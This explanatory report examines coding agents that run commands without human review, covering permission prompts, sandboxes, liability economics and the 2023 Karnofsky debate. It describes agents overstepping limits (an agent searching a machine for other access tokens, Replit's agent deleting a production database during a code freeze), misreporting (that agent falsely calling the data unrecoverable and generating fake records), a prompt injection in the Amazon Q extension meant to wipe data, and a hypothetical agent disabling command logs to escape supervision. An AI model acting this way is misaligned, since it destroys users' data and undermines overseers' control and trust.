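# AI agents that run code without human review, and whether market incentives will limit them

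## How AI agents run code and where a person can check it

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text) connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Coding agents, such as the widely used Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, write software and run commands on a computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

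Coding agents work on real files and machines, often with the access rights of the person who started them. Many of their commands run before anyone has examined them, which this report calls unreviewed execution. The companies that sell and deploy agents decide how much of it to permit, and people disagree about whether lawsuits, lost customers and shareholder pressure will make those companies careful. Judging who is right requires knowing what happens between a user's request and a command taking effect.

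### From a request to a command

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing login test". A test is a small program that checks whether other software behaves as it should, and this one checks that users can log in. The model produces only text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, opens files and runs programs for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex.

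The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, the permissions in force, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's sentence. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. One of the tools is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. A sensible first request here would be `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests.

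Nothing has run on the developer's machine yet. The request is a few lines of structured text that give the tool's name and the command. The harness reads them, determines whether to go ahead, and if so passes the command to the shell. It then adds the shell's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The output shows which test failed, so the model may next ask to read the login file, then to change two lines in it, and then to run the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call.

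Bolin notes that one such turn can include hundreds of tool calls, all prompted by a single sentence from the developer. He adds that the closing message is only part of the agent's output, because the commands may also have changed the machine.

### Where a person can look

A person can step in before the work starts. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's plan mode the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the proposal. Reviewing the proposal is a good way to catch misunderstandings, which are the most common reason for stepping in. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene when an agent misreads the task or heads the wrong way. But the review is poorly suited to catching bad commands, because the agent hasn't written most of its commands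 yet. A step such as "Correct the session handling and rerun the tests" doesn't specify which commands the agent will run.

Once work begins, the harness can pause before running a command and show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve or refuse one proposed action. For the login test, the prompt that Anthropic documents would show the description "Run the test suite", the exact command `npm test`, and a choice of answers, so the person can read the command before deciding whether to allow it.

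When the agent has finished, the developer can read the diff, a line-by-line list of what changed in the code. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work this way, but a diff doesn't show the commands an agent ran. Suppose the login test failed because of stale records in a database, and the agent ran a command that emptied the database before it edited the code. Suppose also that the connection setting pointed to the production system, the live system customers depend on, instead of a test copy. The diff would show only two corrected lines in the login file, and a careful reviewer could approve them and learn only later, from customers, that accounts were missing.

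Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. Their survey of 203 developers suggests that care in reviewing code does not carry over to commands. Of the 105 who said they went carefully through all or most of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. Among the rest the figure was 67%, a difference well within chance. These are volunteers describing their own habits, and approving just one kind of action this way was enough to be counted (for any single kind, between 21% and 36% often did so). Still, the lack of a clear gap between the two groups is hard to explain if code review protects against bad commands. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes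 to production settings without looking closely.

The last place a person can check is the logs, which record what the agent ran. Only 20% of the same developers reported logging or auditing agent actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that 67% check an agent's reasoning trace, logs or sequence of steps. The two figures probably measure different things, since glancing through a trace is much less work than keeping an audit record. Logs come too late to save the emptied database, but the developer can use them to see what to restore, if there is a backup.

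### What the controls cost

Permission prompts need almost no set-up but a lot of attention. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the researchers' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Claude Code's users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. To limit prompts, Claude Code's harness allows a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, so some commands run without review even in the strictest ordinary setting.

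An allow-rule is a setting that lets a class of commands run without a permission prompt. A user can create one with a single click, by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" on the `npm test` prompt, and the harness saves it for later sessions in the same project. Writing good rules takes more thought, because the harness matches a rule against the text of a command, and the text doesn't show everything the command will do. A rule for `git log *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, covers commands that display a project's history. A rule for `git *` covers every command of Git, the program that most developers use to record versions of their code, including the commands that discard work. Anthropic's example of a worse rule is `devbox run *`, which permits any command after the word "run", including deletions. Even `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings list under that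 name, and an agent that can edit the project can edit the script.

Rules do have one advantage over instructions, because the harness enforces them. Writing "never touch the database" in the prompt only influences what the model proposes, but if a rule denies a command, the harness refuses to run it. The rule blocks only the forms of the command that it matches.

Bypass mode turns off permission prompts. It takes no time or set-up, and users turn it on in Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A few checks remain, mainly on commands that would delete the home folder or the root of the disk. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog prompts them to accept responsibility for whatever happens without permission checks. Auto mode,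 now the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions, is a middle option between bypass mode and a prompt for every command. It uses an automated classifier to decide whether an action may run.

Unlike all of these, a sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit which files, machines and networks a program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits while the command runs, so they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox needs no setup on a Mac. Linux users have to install two extra packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, sometimes change the security policy. Windows users need a Linux layer because the sandbox does not run directly on Windows. After setup, the user approves network addresses as commands need them and grants write access to folders outside the project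 one by one.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings leave gaps that a hurried user may not notice. Sandboxed commands can write only inside the project folder, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including files where developers commonly keep the keys to their cloud accounts. If a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has changed that setting. The file and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent could send those keys out if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and gain network access if it had open access to files.

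A sandbox around shell commands does not cover everything else in a session. For the agent's other tools, Anthropic points users to a container or another boundary around the whole program. Bolin says that in Codex, tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own guardrails. No local boundary can prevent a cloud provider's servers from carrying out a deletion if the user has allowed access to the provider's address and the command carries a valid key, because the servers treat the deletion like any other request.

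### What makes an action destructive

Most of a coding agent's changes to code are easy to undo. If it ruins the login file, Git still has the last saved version. An action is destructive when it removes or overwrites something that nobody can restore, or that can be restored only with serious effort or expense. In Git, `git reset --hard` discards changes the developer has not yet recorded, and a force push can overwrite the history a whole team shares. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocks both by default, along with mass deletion in cloud storage and `terraform destroy`, which deletes servers and databases at once. Leaks are effectively destructive too, since nobody can take back a secret after it has been exposed.

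A person cannot always tell from a command's wording whether it is destructive. `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything inside the folder whose name is stored in `DIR`. If `DIR` is empty, the shell turns the command into `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the top of the disk. A person sees the same text in the permission prompt either way. Claude Code therefore handles such deletions specially, and Anthropic advises writing them so that the shell stops with an error when the name is empty.

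The damage an agent can do depends on the credentials it uses. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove that it may do something, and the rights it gives don't depend on the task. Fixing a login test might require access to one test database, but if the key in the project folder belongs to an administrator, a command that uses it can alter every database in the company. Practitioners seem aware of this risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator rights on a machine, while only 23.4% said they would never grant it permission to delete (a further 69.2% were less willing to grant that than other permissions).

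One interviewee, who prefers to carry out deletions personally, relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. That works only if the command that does the damage can't also delete the backup. Some hosting services keep a database's backups in the same storage unit as the database, so deleting the unit deletes both. This risk is relevant to the case of PocketOS, a software company whose database an agent deleted. A backup under a separate account, with a credential the agent never holds, would survive the same command.

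### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic identifies four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and for all four it proposes blocking the action before it runs.

An overeager action is meant to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example from the company's internal incident log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Nothing about this looks hostile, and a resourceful colleague might do something similar, but the colleague would probably know whose tokens they were.

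An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands what its action will affect. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name from a list and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic gives this as an example of what its classifier should block and does not assign it a cause, but it fits best here. Mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. For example, Anthropic counts as overeager a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code.

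In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent. In July 2025 an attacker planted such instructions in the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the planted prompt was meant to wipe data, and the extension had nearly one million installs. The number of people who received the tampered version may have been much smaller.

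The malicious code reached users in version 1.84.0. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, says the code was designed to call the Q agent but failed because of a syntax error (a mistake in the code's grammar). *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that the attacker's error prevented any change to customers' systems, and gives no other reason why the attack did no known damage. AWS withdrew the version and released a clean one, 1.85.0.

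The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical case, an agent repairing the login test also switches off the logging of its commands to escape supervision. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release. Blocking would stop this agent when it tried to disable the logs, whatever its reasons. It would not stop a model whose individual commands all looked innocent. For that case, the company points to a separate check that monitors the model's written reasoning.

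## The 2023 dispute over whether companies would leave AI unmonitored

The argument over whether companies would let AI systems act unchecked predates the coding agents that now do so. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on January 13, 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, he imagined companies handing more and more work to AI systems until people lost control of them. A reader replied on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that ordinary commercial pressure made much of this unlikely.

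Karnofsky had anticipated a version of that reply. Early in the story he told on his blog Cold Takes, companies use AI for customer service, and it gives customers false information or insults them. The companies train the AI to stop, and some observers conclude that "the market takes care of it", since unsafe products won't sell. Karnofsky disagreed, because training against the faults people notice can leave others in place.

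### What each side claimed

In one of Karnofsky's examples, companies tell AIs to make money, and the AIs break into bank accounts. The commenter saw no reason to build an AI that could do that. One model could predict share prices, ordinary code could pick trades that suit the user's tolerance for risk, and a trading bot could place the orders. None of these parts needs the ability to hack. Even a more general system could write a plan for a person to carry out or reject.

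Karnofsky saw some hope in separating plans from their execution, but thought it would be more complex and probably slower than the alternative, which was to tell an AI what you want, "give it access to a terminal/browser and let it go for it". He wrote that the extra effort is justified while AI is unreliable, because the results would otherwise be useless. That reason weakens as AI approaches human ability, and he expected "a constant temptation to skimp on independent checks".

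The commenter predicted that people might sleep in a self-driving car with a good safety record, knowing that it would at least stay on the roads, but would be less likely to let "mostly untested systems" pursue goals unmonitored, by plans nobody could foresee. This would be especially true if the company that deployed the system could be legally liable. Shareholders would also object, since they don't want the company sued, or offline because someone put AI-written code into production without adequate testing. The commenter also expected failures to be easy to spot, because websites would crash, a robbed bank would call the police, and a simple record-keeping module could show what the AI had done.

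Karnofsky replied that as systems improved, people would find that fewer constraints brought better and faster results, with no visible downside. He wrote of the downsides, "You never SEE them, which doesn't mean they don't happen." He compared this to programmers who cut corners and leave their employer with problems that are discovered much later, if ever.

### How the claims hold up

The commenter was wrong about the design of coding agents, which are general models with access to a shell. Someone in the thread had warned of this, pointing out that people used ChatGPT as a coding assistant, a therapist and a narrator of fiction, though each use needed only a fraction of its abilities. The commenter answered that ChatGPT could still only produce text. The models inside coding agents also produce only text, but a harness now turns that text into commands.

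The harness implements some of the commenter's idea. Permission prompts, deny rules and sandboxes are constraints in ordinary code, and plan mode separates a proposal from its execution. Users can switch most of these off, a possibility the commenter did not discuss.

Karnofsky's claim that checks are slow fits what developers now report, one of whom complained of having to click every ten seconds. But the claim applies mainly to checks by people. A sandbox adds little delay once set up, so a company can give up human review and still keep a safeguard.

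His claim about reliability is harder to assess because an agent can have largely unrelated kinds of failure. A developer finds out within minutes if the agent doesn't fix a login test, but if it fixes the test and accidentally empties a database, the task looks finished. Better models fix the test more often, and users who see this relax. But accidental damage to databases may not become rarer at the same rate, and any one user has far fewer chances to observe it.

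The commenter was right that crashed websites and deleted databases get noticed, since customers complain. Leaked passwords and subtle bugs can go unnoticed for a long time, and the commenter conceded more on this point than the general tone suggests. The commenter gave the example of a company that trains an app to build websites by having people rate its work. If all the raters have normal-sized screens, they approve pages that display badly on large screens, and the app goes on producing such pages after release. The commenter disputed the further step from an overlooked bug to an AI that deliberately hides its plans, and much of the later exchange was about whether training would produce an AI capable of that. The risks of running code without review don't depend on the answer, because an agent can delete a database without any secret plan.

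Keeping records is as easy as the commenter supposed, but few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept them. Records may help a victim prove who caused the damage.

The commenter also asked for an example of a task where everyone would miss the downside for months. One reply was "Social media algorithms." The commenter objected that some people must have noticed as soon as conspiracy videos turned up in their recommendations. That is probably right, but it doesn't help the commenter's larger case, because the recommendations continued anyway. A company changes what it does in response to visible failures only if it loses something by them.

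The commenter also argued that the story requires several conditions to hold together, which is less probable than any one of them holding. AI systems have to be failing in known ways, training has to keep failing to fix them, nobody can have found a better method, companies have to deploy the systems anyway, and neither the public nor shareholders can push back hard enough to matter. This is a fair point against a story of global catastrophe, although a single cause, such as pressure to stay ahead of rivals, could bring about several of the conditions. The argument is much weaker against the claim that companies will let AI agents run code without review, which requires only that skipping the review look cheaper to the company that would pay for it.

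The phrase "mostly untested" also makes the prediction vague. A company that has used an agent for three months without an incident won't consider it untested, and the commenter accepted looser supervision for systems with a good record. But the comparison with cars assumed that the car stays on the roads, and a coding agent with an administrator's key has no equivalent limit unless someone builds one. The claim worth testing is therefore that companies that stand to lose money from an agent's mistakes will either check its actions or restrict what it can do.

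### Why companies want agents that act alone

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already made the economic case against keeping a person in charge of every action in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). In the essay, a tool AI only calculates or advises, leaving people to approve and carry out all the actions, while an agent AI acts for itself. Some people hoped that tool AIs would provide the benefits of machine intelligence without the danger, and Karnofsky had himself proposed tool AI as a safer design in 2012. Gwern argued that tools would lose out because they would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable.

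A coding agent illustrates the point about efficiency. If it makes 300 tool calls in a task and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 50 minutes, and the agent sits idle whenever that person is away. Gwern's point about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to try next and learn from the result. A model that can run a test, read the error and try again has an advantage over one that must write correct code on the first attempt.

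*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

Companies can let a system do more than give advice and still restrict what it does. High-frequency trading firms let programs buy and sell without a person approving each order, but they tightly limit the orders a program can place. The firms need speed, and they can get it without giving the program access to everything they own. The same applies to coding agents. Waiting for a person makes an agent much slower, while withholding administrator access usually has little downside. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect human approval of single commands to decline, but a much weaker reason to expect companies to abandon other limits.

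### When someone else pays

The commenter's prediction depends on companies bearing the harm their agents cause, but often they bear only part of it. The rest is an external cost, which falls on people who did not choose to run the agent. If a booking company's agent deleted a month of restaurant reservations, for example, the company would lose some fees and perhaps some customers. The restaurants would also lose revenue and the diners would lose their tables, though neither had any say in how the company supervised its agent.

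Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving, but only after something has gone wrong. Beforehand they can't easily tell which suppliers review their agents' commands, so a careful company pays for review but can't charge more for it. People who aren't customers, such as a stranger whose data leaks, have no business to withdraw. Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes proposes common standards for AI projects for a related reason, comparing them to the Clean Air Act. Few companies would slow their products down to reduce pollution if their rivals didn't, but once the law requires it, reducing pollution becomes part of making a profit.

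Lawsuits can make a company pay for the harm it causes others, but only up to what the company owns. Shavell (1986) studied this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment proof if it cannot fully pay what a court says it owes. A company with $5,000 that causes $50,000 of damage loses $5,000. It would lose the same amount if the damage were $500,000, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger accident rather than the smaller one. Large companies have more to lose, but they can also cause larger accidents, and some put their riskiest business into a subsidiary that owns very little.

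How much care such a company takes depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, and Shavell showed that a company with too few assets to cover the harm then takes too little care. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking reasonable care therefore frees it from all liability, including for harm that care would not have prevented, so even a fairly poor company may find it worthwhile. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell treats the cost of care as something other than money, such as effort. But reviewing commands costs wages, and a company close to bankruptcy pays those wages partly with money its victims would otherwise have collected, which can make care look cheaper to it than Shavell's version implies.

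A company can also avoid paying for harm because nobody connects the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that legal economists had treated this and insolvency as the same problem, and propose separating them. The two problems have different remedies. The commenter's record-keeping module could help a victim find out whose agent leaked a password, but it would not enable an insolvent company to pay. Requiring companies to hold a minimum of assets or carry insurance addresses insolvency. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile. Shavell adds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

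### Racing against rivals

Near the end of the exchange, the commenter listed precautions for a very capable system, such as keeping it off the internet and vetting its inventions before use. Karnofsky called them reasonable but expensive, and thought companies might skip them under intense competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes this problem among its four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI, as an "AI race" in which competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.

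*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, in which only the first one counts. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, q, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

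In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level q. The other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below q − d. Winning that way is worth about q − d to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e) × q, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore lowers its safety to win whenever q − d is greater than (1 − e) × q, or equivalently, whenever q is greater than d/e. Knowing this, the leader keeps its safety at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity (e = 1), the winning team's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%.

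More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so can more teams, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Surprisingly, teams can also take more risk when they know their own and their rivals' abilities, because a team with a narrow lead then knows how much safety it must give up to keep it.

Unlike this race, the market for coding agents has no finish line, and a deleted database hurts some people instead of everyone. The model also leaves out courts and customers, so it can't be used to refute a prediction about lawsuits and lost business. But it does show how companies that would all prefer a careful industry can each end up being careless. Every team in the model suffers from the disaster it causes, so a company that causes harm mostly to others has even less reason for restraint than those teams.

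### A rule for when review pays

A simple calculation brings these arguments together. Reviewing an action before it runs pays for the company when the review costs less than

p × r × s × L

where p is the chance that the action causes harm, r is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, s is the share of the loss the company bears, and L is the size of the loss.

The figures below are invented for illustration. A reviewer who earns $100 an hour and spends ten seconds on an action costs about $0.28. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes harm, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, and the company bears the whole loss, which averages $50,000. The review then saves the company an expected 1/100,000 × 0.9 × 1 × $50,000, or $0.45, which is more than it costs. The table changes one input at a time.

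| Change to the example | Value of one review to the company | Does it pay at $0.28? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 15% of harmful actions (r = 0.15) | $0.075 | No |
| Company bears a tenth of the loss (s = 0.1) | $0.045 | No |
| One action in 1,000,000 causes harm (p = 0.000001) | $0.045 | No |

Review starts to cost the company more than it saves well before any of these extremes. With the other inputs unchanged, this happens if the reviewer catches fewer than about 56% of harmful actions, the company bears less than about 62% of the loss, or harm is rarer than about one action in 160,000. The share that real reviewers catch has to be measured, and experience with Claude Code provides some figures.

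The company skips review in every changed row, but this conflicts with the public's interest only when the company bears a tenth of the loss. In that case, review costs $0.28 and prevents $0.45 in harm, but $0.405 of that benefit goes to other people. Shavell's poor company is in this position because it has $5,000 in assets and faces a $50,000 loss, so s can't be higher than 0.1. When the reviewer catches 15%, review is poor value, and the sensible response is a better check. When harm is rare and the company pays for all of it, skipping review is reasonable for society too.

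A negligence rule can lead a company to pay for review that prevents little of the harm. Suppose a court would accept human review as reasonable care, no matter how few harmful actions the reviewer catches. Without review, the company expects to pay $0.50 per action in damages (1/100,000 × $50,000). With review, it expects to pay no damages, so it saves money by spending $0.28 per action on a reviewer who catches only 15% of the harmful actions. A person now reviews every command, but most of the damage still happens.

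The rule also assumes that the company knows p, and it usually won't. If one action in 100,000 causes harm, a company that has run 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of having seen no harm. Its managers may well conclude from this luck that the agent is safe, and could stop reviewing its actions. To be 95% confident that harm is rarer than one action in 160,000, they would need nearly half a million actions without an incident. This is Karnofsky's point about unseen downsides, and it holds even if every failure is obvious when it happens.

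A company can also review only some actions. Suppose 1% of the actions in the example carry all the risk. The chance of harm from each of those is then one in 1,000, and reviewing one is worth $45, while reviewing any other action is worth nothing. A company that can identify the dangerous 1% should check those carefully and let the rest run without review. But the text of a command doesn't always show whether it is dangerous.

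Safer agents can also do more damage in total. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, one in 100,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewers stop nine of the ten harmful actions, and the one they miss does $50,000 of damage. The agents then become ten times safer, and the company stops reviewing their actions, as the rule recommends. Because the agents are now so convenient, the company uses them a hundred times as much. Of their 100 million actions a year, 100 cause harm, and the damage is $5 million. Reviewing every action would cost about $28 million and prevent $4.5 million of damage, so the company's choice is reasonable. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what the agents' extra work is worth and on who pays the $5 million.

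### AutoGPT, spring 2023

Within three months of Karnofsky's post, a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that let anyone try what Karnofsky had described. It came out on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The user typed in a role and a few goals. GPT-4 then chose steps one at a time, and the program carried them out by searching the web, writing files or running code.

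By default, AutoGPT paused before each step until the user approved it. The user could also approve a batch of steps in advance, or remove the need for approval by starting the program in "continuous mode". According to the project's instructions, this mode was potentially dangerous and might lead AutoGPT to take actions the user would not normally authorise.

Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had starred AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub, though a star is a bookmark and measures interest more than use. In April an anonymous user ran AutoGPT in continuous mode with goals that included destroying humanity, and published the results under the name ChaosGPT. The program looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did no known damage.

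So at least some people were willing to run a mostly untested system unmonitored, without knowing what plan it would produce. This doesn't contradict the commenter, who had written about what most people would want and had expected developers to take precautions like the default setting. It is also weak evidence about companies, because many of AutoGPT's users were hobbyists with no shareholders and little risk of being sued. The program often repeated itself or lost track of its goal while running up charges for GPT-4, so anyone who wanted results had a practical reason to keep watching. Karnofsky was worried about what people would do once that reason was gone, and testing this would require better agents, used by companies that have to consider shareholders and lawsuits.

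## Replit: an agent deletes a customer's database during a code freeze

By the summer of 2025, companies such as Replit were selling agents far more capable than AutoGPT. Replit's users describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes the code, runs the commands and helps put the app online. People call this vibe coding, and Replit advertised "the safest place for vibe coding" on its website. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the database of a customer who was posting public daily updates about using it.

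### What happened

Jason Lemkin invests in software start-ups and founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he wanted to build "a commercial grade app" and began posting about the experiment on X on July 13, its fourth day. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he was delighted at first. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, and another $200 the day before.

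Lemkin was also trying to stop the agent from changing things. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter a program, by typing it into the conversation. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), his directives included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He was asking for something like a permission prompt, but Replit's software did not enforce the request. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his July 18 post, in which he wrote that he had gone back to work the previous morning despite Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day the agent had deleted his production database.

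The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission because it "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also wrote that the data was gone for good, that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database, and that every version had been destroyed. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

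The agent's wrong answer about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin could have checked the guide, but he believed the agent.

### How much of the story is established

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Fortune quotes his post on X, which said that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He acknowledged the complaints about the code freeze only in general terms. Lemkin reported that the agent kept breaking the freeze, and screenshots of his conversation with it support his account.

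Other details are less certain. The record counts come from the agent's own admission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account connects those warnings to the freeze, but The Register reports the remark next to a different complaint, that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. SFist describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but in The Register's chronology, Lemkin complained about fake data that hid bugs before he reported the deletion.

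Reports also disagree about whether and how the data was recovered. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary, reports permanent data loss, which Lemkin's own posts contradict. Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The last two accounts could both be right, since the rollback was Replit's feature.

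The only evidence that the agent panicked is its own statement. When asked to explain an action, a language model writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, but it has no reliable record of what caused the action. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* gives a similar warning about the agent's confession in the later PocketOS case. The Replit agent's explanation also doesn't cover why queries came back empty while the records were still there. Replit's logs might show the reason.

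Lemkin called the agent's false statement about rollbacks a lie. Ignorance explains it at least as well, because SaaStr itself notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Whether the agent lied or didn't know makes little difference to a customer trying to recover data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

### Why the freeze did not hold

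Landymore also quotes a message in which the Replit agent wrongly described the freeze as "specifically designed to prevent exactly this kind of damage". The freeze was only a sentence in the prompt, and no rule in Replit's harness enforced it.

The agent's account had permission to delete records. The database received a valid credential and a command, but not the conversation about the freeze, so the freeze could not prevent the deletion.

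Repeating an instruction in capitals may make the model more likely to follow it, but it doesn't change what the agent has permission to do. Suppose the agent breaks the instruction in only one action out of 1,000. If each action carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 actions is 63%. An agent that takes hundreds of actions per request can reach 1,000 within a day.

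Enforcing a code freeze requires removing the agent's permission to change the database. The database owner can do this by giving the agent an account that can read records but not change or delete them. If the agent uses that account, a delete command fails, whatever error the model makes. SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true code freeze impossible, and that the agent had direct access to the production database while it was still building the app. Lemkin had not realised that the preview and live versions of his app shared one database. On July 20 he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

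Locking the code alone wouldn't have saved the records either, since they were in the database.

### What Replit changed

Masad apologised on X on July 20. According to NDTV, he said Replit was separating development databases from production databases and creating a planning-only mode. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation of what had gone wrong. SaaStr's later review of Replit's fixes mentions neither. A refund of the usage charges Lemkin had listed by July 17 would have come to a little over $800.

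The most important change was separating the development database from the production database. Replit's *Development and production* states that the agent can edit the development database but not the production database, and that it reads production data only from a read-only copy. If the agent removes a column during development, the removal reaches the production database only when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

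Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, says it is standard practice to keep development and production databases separate, and explains that Replit began with one shared database because it made changes simpler. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, an undated thread on Replit's forum, users wanted separate databases, and a reply offered workarounds because Replit did not directly support them. Replit therefore left out a familiar safeguard for convenience until an accident drew attention to its absence.

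Replit introduced the separate databases as a beta, or trial version, for new apps, and planned to extend them to everyone later. Blasting News' *Replit, Masad e il pivot da un miliardo* (2026) overstates how complete the repair was when it credits the company with putting up the barrier in 48 hours. Under an older system, copying an app could leave two apps connected to the same database, and Replit shut down the last of those shared databases only on June 8, 2026.

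Some risk remains in the current design. Replit's documentation warns that a user who renames a table must confirm the rename when publishing or lose the table's data. Replit sells mainly to people who don't program, and they may not know what they are approving. Replit's limits on the agent cover the production database that Replit manages. If customers connect an app to an outside database instead, the agent's limits there presumably depend on the credential they give it.

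The planning-only mode lets a user discuss an app while the agent can't change it. It resembles the separation of plans from execution that Karnofsky and his commenter discussed in 2023. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. That doubt is reasonable, because the restriction ends when the user returns to building.

These changes reduce what a bad command can destroy, but the agent still runs commands in development without a person reviewing each one. This partly fits the claim that a company with money at stake will either check its agent's actions or restrict them, although Replit added the restrictions only after the agent had deleted the database.

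### Did the publicity cost Replit anything?

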